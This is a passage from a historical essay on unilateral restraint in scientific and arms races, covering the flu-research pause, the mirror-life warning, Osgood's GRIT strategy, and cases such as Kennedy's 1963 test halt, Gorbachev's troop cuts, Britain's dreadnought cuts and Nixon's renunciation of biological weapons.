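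Bird flu researchers had a harder case, because they had already done the experiments. The H5N1 virus often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details when publishing the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

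The signers defended the research and said they wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments discuss it, so conscience was probably not their only motive. Sixty days was too short for that discussion, and the pause continued until January 2013. By then the advisory board had reversed its position on revised versions of both teams' papers, and the papers had been published in full. The pause delayed further experiments for a year but did not keep the original findings secret.

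When they ended the pause, the researchers said work should resume only where governments had settled the conditions for it. The dispute continued, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous in this way. It lifted that halt in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this type until officials wrote a stricter policy.

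The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that few natural predators could control it. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. They thought building one would take at least a decade.

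Some of the authors had worked towards creating a mirror cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave the project up. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists did not all agree on where research should stop, because some mirror molecules could make useful drugs, but the tools for producing them could also help researchers create a mirror cell. That same year, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

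### Why some of these efforts lasted longer

Having few competitors helps, but it was not enough in 1939, when two groups led the field and one refused to withhold its results. Breit's committee succeeded a year later even though many more laboratories were involved, partly because nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. A cooperative editor could stop a paper even if its author had not thought about secrecy.

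Funders had similar power over the biologists, most of whom worked in universities and depended on public grants. The flu researchers' own pause lasted a year, and the government's funding halt lasted more than three years. But funders can control only people who need their money. The NIH rules of 1976 did not bind private companies, and American funders could not stop a laboratory that another government paid for.

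How soon anyone expected to profit also mattered. In 1974 there were no gene-splicing products, and Boyer had not yet co-founded Genentech to make them. By 1977 several groups were competing to clone the gene for insulin, and one in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for that use. The group said it had destroyed the results. The scientists who warned against mirror life did so before anyone had a product to lose, whereas AI companies that withhold a finished model give up immediate sales.

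Scientists also found it easier to hold back when their colleagues saw restraint as responsible. Fermi and Joliot-Curie considered secrecy a breach of scientific ethics, and most physicists changed their minds only because of the war. Berg's group asked for less, because scientists could delay an experiment and still discuss it openly. Colleagues who heard of a forbidden experiment could object, and the laboratory that ran it would have struggled to publish the results.

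The three biological efforts were also collective from the start. A few people began each one, but they recruited the leading researchers in the field before announcing anything, including some whose own work they wanted to stop. By contrast, Szilard was acting alone and had no university post when he first wrote to Paris, and Fermi's letter two days later gave the French good reason to think that Columbia would publish.

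## When did a government's restraint bring its rival along?

A government can hold back more safely than the physicists of 1939 could, because it can give up part of a programme and keep enough weapons to protect itself if nobody follows. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood based a strategy on this advantage and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement, invites the other to respond, and takes larger steps if the other side does.

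### Osgood's rules

Osgood thought of GRIT as an arms race in reverse. In an arms race, each side's move provokes a stronger one from the other, and he saw no reason why steps to reduce tension could not build on each other in the same way. His early examples, in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), included closing some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not mean to strike first.

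In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) set out ten rules, four of which protect the side that moves first. That side keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to resist an attack. It takes bigger risks only after the other side has responded, so if no response comes, its next step stays about the same size. It also varies the type and place of its steps so that it does not become weak in any one area.

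The next three rules are meant to get a response. The first mover makes clear that it sincerely wants to reduce tension, announces each step publicly in advance, and invites the other side to do something similar. It leaves the choice of response open because Osgood thought an exact request would sound like a demand backed by a threat. The remaining rules are meant to make the offer believable. The first mover carries out each announced step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing, continues for a considerable time without an answer, and chooses steps that outsiders can verify.

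In the stag hunt described earlier (4 for holding back together, 3 for racing, 0 for holding back alone), a government can benefit from starting small. If it sees only an even chance that its rival will respond, holding back completely would lose it 1 on average compared with racing. A step a tenth as large would lose it only 0.1 on average and could give it an even chance of gaining 1. If the rival responds, and this shows that it would respond to a full step too, the government can then hold back completely and get 4 instead of 3.

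The second "if" is the weak point. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who favours GRIT, cites an objection by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler. He argues that nothing in the strategy ensures that a rival who reciprocates low-stakes steps will still be trustworthy when the stakes and the temptation to cheat are greater.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested parts of the strategy in laboratory games, many of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes reviewed the results in *Influence Strategies*. Copying an opponent's last move usually encourages cooperation, but one lapse can lock both players into retaliating. A generous opening helps. In one experiment, copying worked better if the player had first cooperated unconditionally, and the longer the player had done so, up to ten rounds, the better it worked.

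In another experiment, the most successful players retaliated 60 per cent of the time after a first offence, 80 per cent after a second and always after a third, and returned to cooperation just as gradually. Players who were slow to retaliate but quick to forgive encouraged opponents to exploit them repeatedly.

People responded best to conciliatory moves from a stronger opponent and worst to those from a weaker one. They also responded more when the move required a larger sacrifice from the opponent, presumably because it then looked sincere. This is in tension with Osgood's advice to begin with small steps, since a step small enough to be safe may not convince anyone. President Sadat of Egypt began with a large step in 1977, when he travelled to Jerusalem. The visit badly damaged his standing in the Arab world but opened the way to peace with Israel.

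Pruitt and colleagues found little evidence for some of Osgood's other advice, such as continuing when the rival does not respond and varying the steps. Copying the other player's moves also failed with players who cared more about beating their opponent than about their own score, which is discouraging for races in which a rival mainly wants to win. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, was more positive. After reviewing studies of states as well as experiments, he concluded that general reciprocity, with unilateral steps to break a deadlock, usually works. However, it is much harder with states than in experiments to tell whether a step caused the rival's response.

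### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called on Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The commitment depended on what competitors did, but it took effect without anyone else's agreement.

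Khrushchev replied on 15 June. According to Osgood, he welcomed the American move and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. On 2 July he proposed banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Sakharov had favoured this limited ban, but Khrushchev had flatly rejected it until late that spring. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August.

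Osgood considered this the one real trial of GRIT between states, but Kennedy probably did not intend it as one. Bidgood found that someone in Michigan had sent the White House a copy of Osgood's 1962 book. But according to a 1987 article in the Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

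Kennedy gave up little that he still wanted. The United States had finished its latest series of atmospheric tests the previous November (Kennedy 1962, *Statement by the President on the Conclusion of Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*). His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him in 1962 that a complete test ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in weapons design. The military chiefs disagreed and wanted to test in every environment, so the pledge did have a political downside. Officials also kept open the option of atmospheric testing. The Office of the Historian's document list *June 1963* records that a meeting on test preparations eight days after the speech covered atmospheric tests overseas.

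Much of the Soviet response was under way before Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks, and Kennedy used the speech to announce them. *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (N.Z. Press Association) reports that the New York Times called Khrushchev's agreement the "big new fact". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes other reasons for the Soviet change. Besides being alarmed by the missile crisis, Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which opposed the treaty, and feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. A ban that left out underground tests also needed no foreign inspectors, whom he regarded as spies. Even his halt to bomber production may have been a small sacrifice, because the Soviet Union was by then putting its money into missiles.

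The speech probably still made a difference. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt and let the Soviet press print it, and within about three weeks he proposed the limited ban. An earlier pause suggests that the halt to testing mattered less than what came with it. In January, during an earlier round of talks, Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*), but those talks failed over the number of inspections. In June he combined a halt with a public change of tone, and the limited ban that followed avoided the dispute over inspections. The Moscow talks would probably have taken place without the speech, but they might not have produced a treaty in under two weeks.

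The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. In return for supporting it, the American military chiefs wanted an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring of other countries. The government began preparing larger underground tests in the month it signed the treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Underground testing then increased, and radioactive gas from some explosions drifted across borders. France and China never signed the treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980.

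The treaty still protected many people from fallout. A preliminary American government study in 2001 suggested that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian Richard Rhodes thought the treaty also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

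By the autumn the exchange of concessions had stalled. The Clinton St. Quarterly draws on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who blamed objections from West Germany, the approaching presidential election and a fear in Washington that hopes were running too high. The Soviet Union had begun to make its own offers, and the American government had to either answer them or spoil the new mood. Osgood's rules protect a government if its rival does not respond, but they are less useful when the rival responds so readily that the government would have to give up more than it intended.

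### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987, but the United States did not follow. In 1988 he took a much larger step than Kennedy had. On 7 December he told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would also withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks from Europe. He said the cuts did not depend on negotiations.

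The Soviet Union could give up tank divisions without much risk. NATO, the Western alliance, had just counted about 51,500 tanks on the Soviet side in Europe and 16,400 on its own. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the army and more on the civilian economy. But the divisions he gave up were among the forces NATO feared most in a surprise attack, and Soviet commanders still wanted them, though Gorbachev had probably decided that the country was better off without them.

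The United States took almost six months to respond. The new president, George H. W. Bush, first ordered a policy review, and in May 1989 he proposed that each superpower keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside Soviet territory. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited each to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, which required the Soviet side to give up far more than NATO.

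Gorbachev's announcement probably sped up that treaty. Earlier talks on troops in central Europe had dragged on since 1973, partly because the Soviet side would not admit how many soldiers it had there. By cutting first, Gorbachev showed he would accept unequal reductions. But the alliances had been preparing new talks since 1987, and the revolutions of 1989 brought down the communist governments that hosted Soviet troops. By the time negotiators finished, much of the Soviet army was leaving eastern Europe anyway. The Soviet military also moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals before the treaty was signed, which put them beyond its limits.

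### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The fastest and largest exchange came three years later. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts in return eight days later.

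| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Destroy all artillery shells and missile warheads, about 2,150 | Destroy all artillery shells, missile warheads and mines |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from ships and attack submarines | Remove from ships and attack submarines |
| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert |
| Long-range missiles taken off alert | 450 | 503 |

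Gorbachev added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended the cuts. By May the other republics had sent their tactical weapons to Russia, and by July the United States had completed its withdrawal.

Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. The shells and short-range missiles would have landed on Germany, by then united and an ally, or on countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. In 1990 he had cancelled plans to modernise these weapons. Many naval officers were also glad to stop carrying nuclear weapons on ships. But he did give up bargaining power, because the United States could have kept these weapons to trade away in negotiations, and for years it had refused to discuss limits on naval ones.

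Gorbachev's reply followed Bush's announcement so quickly, and matched it so closely, that the announcement must have shaped it. Gorbachev needed little persuading. He had wanted talks on tactical weapons since the late 1980s, and after the coup he had his own reasons to pull them back. The obstacle had been mainly on the American side, and Bush removed it. Bidgood counts the exchange as a success for GRIT, but Bush ignored some of Osgood's advice by starting with a very large step and naming the Soviet weapons he wanted destroyed in return.

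Both leaders could move fast because they left out verification. The treaty on long-range weapons they had signed in July took nine years to negotiate and included detailed inspection rules. The withdrawals had no inspections and no legal force, and the two sides did not exchange figures. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of tactical warheads in 1991 ran from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so nobody outside the Soviet government could work out what share of them Gorbachev had promised to destroy. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete the promised cuts, which Russia denied. In the early 2020s the American government estimated that Russia still had between 1,000 and 2,000 such warheads, while the United States had about 200. Even so, the cuts removed thousands of the weapons that a breakaway army or a thief could most easily have seized.

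### The pledge on anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The explosion left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station took shelter. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth, and she invited other countries to make the same promise.

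The step followed several of Osgood's rules. It was public and limited, and other countries could easily check it because many of them track debris. The United States also gave up very little. It had already shown that it could shoot down a satellite, most recently in 2008, and it owned far more satellites than anyone else, so it had the most to lose from debris. The pledge let it keep all its missiles and did not cover other ways of attacking satellites, such as lasers, jamming and weapons already in orbit.

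Canada joined in May 2022, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and others. In December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2024, 37 countries had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. Of these, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite this way. China, Russia and India, the three other countries that had done so, had not joined.

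No country is known to have carried out such a test between Harris's announcement and the end of 2024, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked. There had been only four between 2007 and 2021, about one every four years. If tests came at random at that rate, there would have been roughly an even chance of seeing none in the later period even without the pledge. The support of 155 governments may make the next test more embarrassing for the country that carries it out. But Russia has continued to develop other weapons for use in space. In 2024 American officials said it was working on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

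## When did a government's restraint go unanswered?

In four cases before the anti-satellite pledge, a government held back and its main rival built more, cheated or eventually resumed racing. The restraint was not necessarily a mistake, because the government may have been no worse off than if it had carried on, and it may have done some good regardless of what the rival did.

### Britain builds fewer battleships

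Henry Campbell-Bannerman's Liberal government took office in Britain in December 1905, promising to spend less on the army and navy. Two months later the navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose speed and guns made older battleships look out of date. The outgoing Conservatives had planned to start four ships of this type each year. In July 1906 the Liberals cut that year's number to three, and ordered two ocean-going destroyers instead of five and eight submarines instead of twelve. The changes reduced the programme's eventual cost from about £9.3 million to £6.8 million, according to Hansard's record of the parliamentary debate, *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*.

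The government planned only two dreadnoughts for the following year, with a third to be added if the upcoming peace conference at The Hague did not agree to limit armaments. The admirals supported the cuts and considered the navy's strength overwhelming. One member of Parliament explained that Britain could build a dreadnought in two years while Germany needed three and a half, so Britain could start eighteen months later and still finish at the same time.

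Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, doubted that the cuts would persuade anyone abroad. The government told foreigners it had reduced the navy for the sake of peace, but told the British the navy could still match any two rivals combined. Balfour pointed out that the delegates at The Hague would read both kinds of speech.

Campbell-Bannerman put his case in a new weekly, the *Nation*, on 2 March 1907. Spender's *The Life of the Right Hon. Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, G.C.B* reprints the article. He argued that a naval race could end only in economic exhaustion, because fleets lack the natural limits that frontiers and population place on armies. He wrote that Britain would cut further if others did, and that the world knew British sea power threatened nobody. He sincerely thought the growth of armaments was a curse, but a few days earlier he had told a Russian correspondent that the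 main motive was to save British taxpayers' money.

Many Germans saw the country with the largest navy asking everyone to stop while it was ahead. The Spectator (1907) argued that only an offer to give up British naval supremacy would have done any good in Germany, and called such an offer unthinkable. The British government was also reorganising its army so that it could send 160,000 men abroad, and some people in Berlin suspected a plan to put pressure on Germany. On 30 April the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, announced that Germany would not discuss limits at The Hague. In August, with the German delegates absent, the conference declared further study of the question "highly desirable". Britain also offered to exchange building plans every year with any willing country, as the Press Association's *Limiting Armaments* reported, and then started the third ship.

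In 1908 Germany passed a law, only three sentences long, to replace its battleships after 20 years instead of 25. According to the Admiralty's explanation in Hansard (1911), this raised the number of large ships that Germany would start each year from three to four until 1911. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the British navy, later gave Parliament the number of large armoured ships that each country had actually started, which appears in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*:

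| Year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 1 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 5 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

In late 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin began reporting that Germany was secretly ordering ships ahead of schedule. Trevor Dawson, of the British arms company Vickers, went to check. A shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due for months. The British had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. They now feared it would have 17, or even 21, while Britain would have only 18. Balfour warned that Germany might have 25 by July 1912, according to The Spectator (1909). The public demanded eight new ships at once, and the navy's senior admirals threatened to resign.

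McKenna had come to the navy as a cost-cutter, but the reports changed his mind. In July 1909 he told Parliament that Britain had tried for three years to set an example and that it would not be safe to continue. The government would build four dreadnoughts in addition to the four already planned for that year.

The alarm was partly justified. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* showed that Germany had promised the contracts for two ships months early. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's building programme, admitted this but said he had only wanted a better price. The British were wrong to conclude that Germany would finish the ships early. Its yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, and neither of the two entered service ahead of time.

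Britain's restraint barely weakened it at sea. At the Conservatives' rate it would have started twelve ships in three years rather than the eight it did start, and the extra four of 1909 made up the difference. McKenna himself said that there was not yet "the faintest ground for alarm". But the government gained almost nothing by holding back. It postponed some spending, then had to pay for a crash programme that divided the cabinet and made further restraint politically harder.

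Britain probably did not provoke the German build-up by cutting its own programme. Tirpitz was already planning a guaranteed three large ships a year in November 1905, before the Liberals took office. British calm may have helped him to ask for more, because his plan depended on getting through several years in which his fleet would be too weak to fight Britain's. More British ships would have ended that calm sooner but would not have given Germany a reason to stop. The encyclopedia article *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online) concludes that neither country would negotiate over the essentials of its build-up. Britain wanted a cheaper way to stay well ahead, and Germany wanted to catch up.

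### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living organisms such as bacteria to cause disease. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. The government destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but kept working on defences. As *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out, the programme had just begun to succeed after 25 years, so Nixon was giving up weapons that might have worked.

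His advisers nevertheless thought that the country would lose little. The official view was that biological weapons were too unpredictable, because an infection might spread slowly, die out in the wrong weather or reach friendly troops and civilians. The United States could also threaten an attacker with nuclear weapons.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had already encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), he ran into his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, at an airport while Kissinger was looking into the question. Meselson argued that cheap weapons of mass killing would help poorer countries threaten the United States far more than they would help the United States. He could appeal to self-interest and speak directly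 to the official preparing the decision, advantages Szilard lacked in 1945. But Nixon's other advisers overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary, so Meselson may mainly have strengthened a case that was already winning. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's legacy, so it has reason to present the decision as wise leadership.

In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's original draft had provided for inspections, but the two superpowers left them out. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before it signed. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network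 of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. One of its programmes, Ferment, developed weapons against people, and another, Ekology, developed them against livestock and crops.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it came into force in March 1975. A leading Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and began to describe the country's biological weapons programme. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders then discussed how to keep hiding the programme from the British and American governments.

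American intelligence may have made this worse. In the late 1960s it used double agents to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. One was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff drew attention to the operation and asked whether it had been too clever. If Soviet officials believed the agents, Nixon's announcement would have looked like a cover story. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the most detailed history of the Soviet programme, called the deception "a horrendous mistake".

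How much the deception mattered is uncertain. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, says only that it may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans were cheating. Soviet work on biological weapons went back decades, and the small group of senior scientists and military officers who pressed for the expansion might have got their way without any American lies. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews than from official records, many of which both countries still keep secret. Former weapons scientists also have an obvious reason to say they thought the other side was doing the same.

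The Soviet Union promised, as Nixon had, to give up biological weapons, but it secretly expanded its programme. The United States no longer had an equivalent arsenal, but it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union never attacked it with germs. The people known to have died because of the Soviet programme were mostly Soviet citizens, including more than 60 killed in 1979 when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. Keeping the American arsenal would probably not have prevented the expansion, since the Soviet Union had been building its own weapons while the Americans still had theirs. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, note that both countries had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s.

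Nixon did more good through the Biological Weapons Convention than through his direct influence on Moscow. Britain had proposed a treaty before he renounced biological weapons, but the United States could hardly have signed one while keeping them. More than 180 countries now belong to the convention. It gave the British and American governments a clear rule to point to when they confronted the Soviet Union in 1990, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. Nixon's decision also removed an arsenal that could have leaked or given other countries a reason to build their own. The treaty's great weakness was its lack of inspections, which allowed a country that wanted to cheat to do so for well over a decade.

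### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 worked at first. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* recounts that Khrushchev announced in March that the Soviet Union would stop testing, and that Eisenhower agreed to join about five months later. Both sides carried out more tests before the pause began in November. It lasted almost three years without a signed treaty.

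Negotiators tried to turn the moratorium into a permanent ban but could not agree on inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver, and feared that inspectors would find out. Officials in both countries also wanted to resume testing. Burr and Montford describe pressure in America to test small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again but promised to give notice first, so by then each side was relying on little more than the other's continued restraint.

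On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, quickly offered a ban on atmospheric tests, but by 5 September the Soviet Union had exploded three bombs. Kennedy ordered underground tests that day, according to the Office of the Historian.

The Soviet Union had prepared well. In the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official named Scoville estimated that it had been arranging equipment and transport since the spring and energetically designing new weapons since 1958. The United States was less ready and did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until the following year. Kennedy's science advisers believed the Soviet Union had improved its arsenal in the meantime.

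The Americans lost some ground by trusting the moratorium, but McNamara's advice to Kennedy in 1962 suggests that they kept their overall lead. They could have lost less ground without breaking the moratorium by keeping laboratories and test sites ready, as the military chiefs later demanded.

The pause spared the world almost three years of fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, though some of that fallout was only postponed. The tests that followed included Sakharov's 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. *Physics Today* credits the moratorium with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty, while *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history on the website Atomic Archive, gives more weight to public anger at the fallout once testing resumed. Both may be right, because the moratorium kept negotiators talking and its collapse showed what would happen if they failed. But if public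 anger mattered most, the treaty came partly from the moratorium's collapse, which nobody could have planned.

### Gorbachev stops testing alone

Gorbachev announced his nuclear test halt on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. It was to last until the end of the year, but he extended it three times. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union was ahead in its testing programme, that nobody could verify a ban reliably and that American weapons needed updating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*.

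By the Soviet count, the United States carried out 26 tests during the halt, including four it had not announced. Gorbachev had warned that he would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place in early February, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb later that month.

The halt did unexpectedly open the Soviet Union to foreign monitoring. Soviet governments had long resisted inspections, and before 1963 they had refused an American demand for up to five visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could place seismometers, which record ground movements, around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American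 environmental group, raised $1 million for the project. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), von Hippel's memoir, American seismologists had set up the instruments by July 1986. They brought their first recordings, which showed earthquakes but no nuclear tests, to a scientific meeting in Moscow.

That autumn Soviet officers even took foreign visitors into a tunnel at the test site. The site's commander told them that workers had stopped digging when the moratorium began, seven months before the tunnel would have been ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Break With Secrecy, Let Foreigners View Main Nuclear Test Site*. If true, this weakens the American argument that the Soviet Union had paused only because it had finished its tests. This openness had limits. When the Soviet Union was about to resume testing, it told the Americans to switch off their instruments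 for at least three days. The instruments could therefore help confirm that nobody was testing, but could not measure the tests themselves.

The United States carried out 26 nuclear tests during Gorbachev's year-and-a-half moratorium, while the Soviet Union carried out none, but this did the Soviet Union no obvious harm. It had carried out 16 tests since the moratorium by mid-September 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. Both sides already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, so the pause did not leave the Soviet Union defenceless. Gorbachev was taking a smaller risk than a country that stopped work before it had a deterrent.

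The seismologists gave Western supporters of a test ban a practical answer to one of Reagan's objections. American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the site to test the monitoring method. Shortly afterwards, in September 1987, the two governments agreed to begin full talks on testing by 1 December. They did not agree to stop testing, and because the American government also wanted to test new weapons, better monitoring could not satisfy it.

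Gorbachev's persistence contributed something to later test bans, but it is hard to say how much. The nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis traces a path from the last Soviet test in October 1990, through a new Soviet moratorium in 1991 and an American one in 1992, to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. By then the Cold War was over. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Halt to Underground Tests for 4 Months* also describes how popular protest in Kazakhstan had pushed Soviet testing away from the site there before the 1991 moratorium. Those changes would have made a ban easier even if Gorbachev had never stopped testing in 1985.

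### What set the answered cases apart?

The table compares these cases with three in which at least some countries responded. The costs and aims are rough judgements.

| Restraint | Visibility | Cost when made | Verification | Rival's aims | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British battleships, 1906–09 | Public | Moderate | Partial | Catch up at sea | Germany built more |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Public | Moderate | Good for tests in the air | Improve its weapons | Mutual halt, then Soviet resumption |
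| Biological weapons, 1969 | Public, but undercut by deception | Low | None | Expand in secret | Soviet Union signed a ban and cheated |
| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | Public | Low | Good | Limit tests on acceptable terms | Treaty within two months |
| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985–87 | Public | Moderate | Good from 1986 | Keep testing | United States kept testing |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Public | Low to moderate | None | Withdraw similar weapons | Soviet Union made matching cuts |
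| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Public | Low | Good | Keep military options open | Many countries joined, but not Russia or China |

Every government announced its restraint, so the announcements do not distinguish the successes from the failures. But Britain weakened its message by expanding its army at the same time, and the United States weakened its own by spreading false reports of cheating.

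Gorbachev gave up more in 1985 than Kennedy did in 1963 and got less in return, even though a larger concession might seem more sincere. Verification did not guarantee that the other side would respond, and it was not always necessary. The Americans kept testing while their own scientists listened for Soviet explosions, yet in 1991 the two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without any inspections. The lack of checks did the most damage in the biological weapons case, where one side had decided to cheat.

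The rival's aims are the explanation that best fits the results. Khrushchev and Gorbachev responded to Kennedy and Bush with steps they already had their own reasons to take, whereas Tirpitz wanted a bigger fleet and Reagan wanted to keep testing. It is easy to infer a rival's aims from its response, but that makes the explanation circular. Its earlier requests and refusals are more useful evidence. Gorbachev had sought talks on tactical nuclear weapons for years before Bush acted, while Bülow turned down talks on naval limits a year before Germany sped up its shipbuilding.

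Seven cases are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered, especially as the Soviet Union or Russia was involved in six of them. The cases also affected each other, since the Americans and Soviets who negotiated in 1963 had already seen one moratorium collapse. Whether each case was a success or a failure is also debatable. The test moratorium would have counted as a success in 1960, and the anti-satellite pledge counts as a failure if only Russia's and China's responses matter.

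## Does joining a race to make it safer work?

Someone who doubts that rivals will hold back may decide that competing with them is the responsible course. Leo Szilard took this view in the summer of 1939, a few months after he failed to persuade the French not to publish their fission research. If German physicists could learn the principles of a bomb from the journals, he wanted America to start work on one too.

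### A bomb to deter Germany

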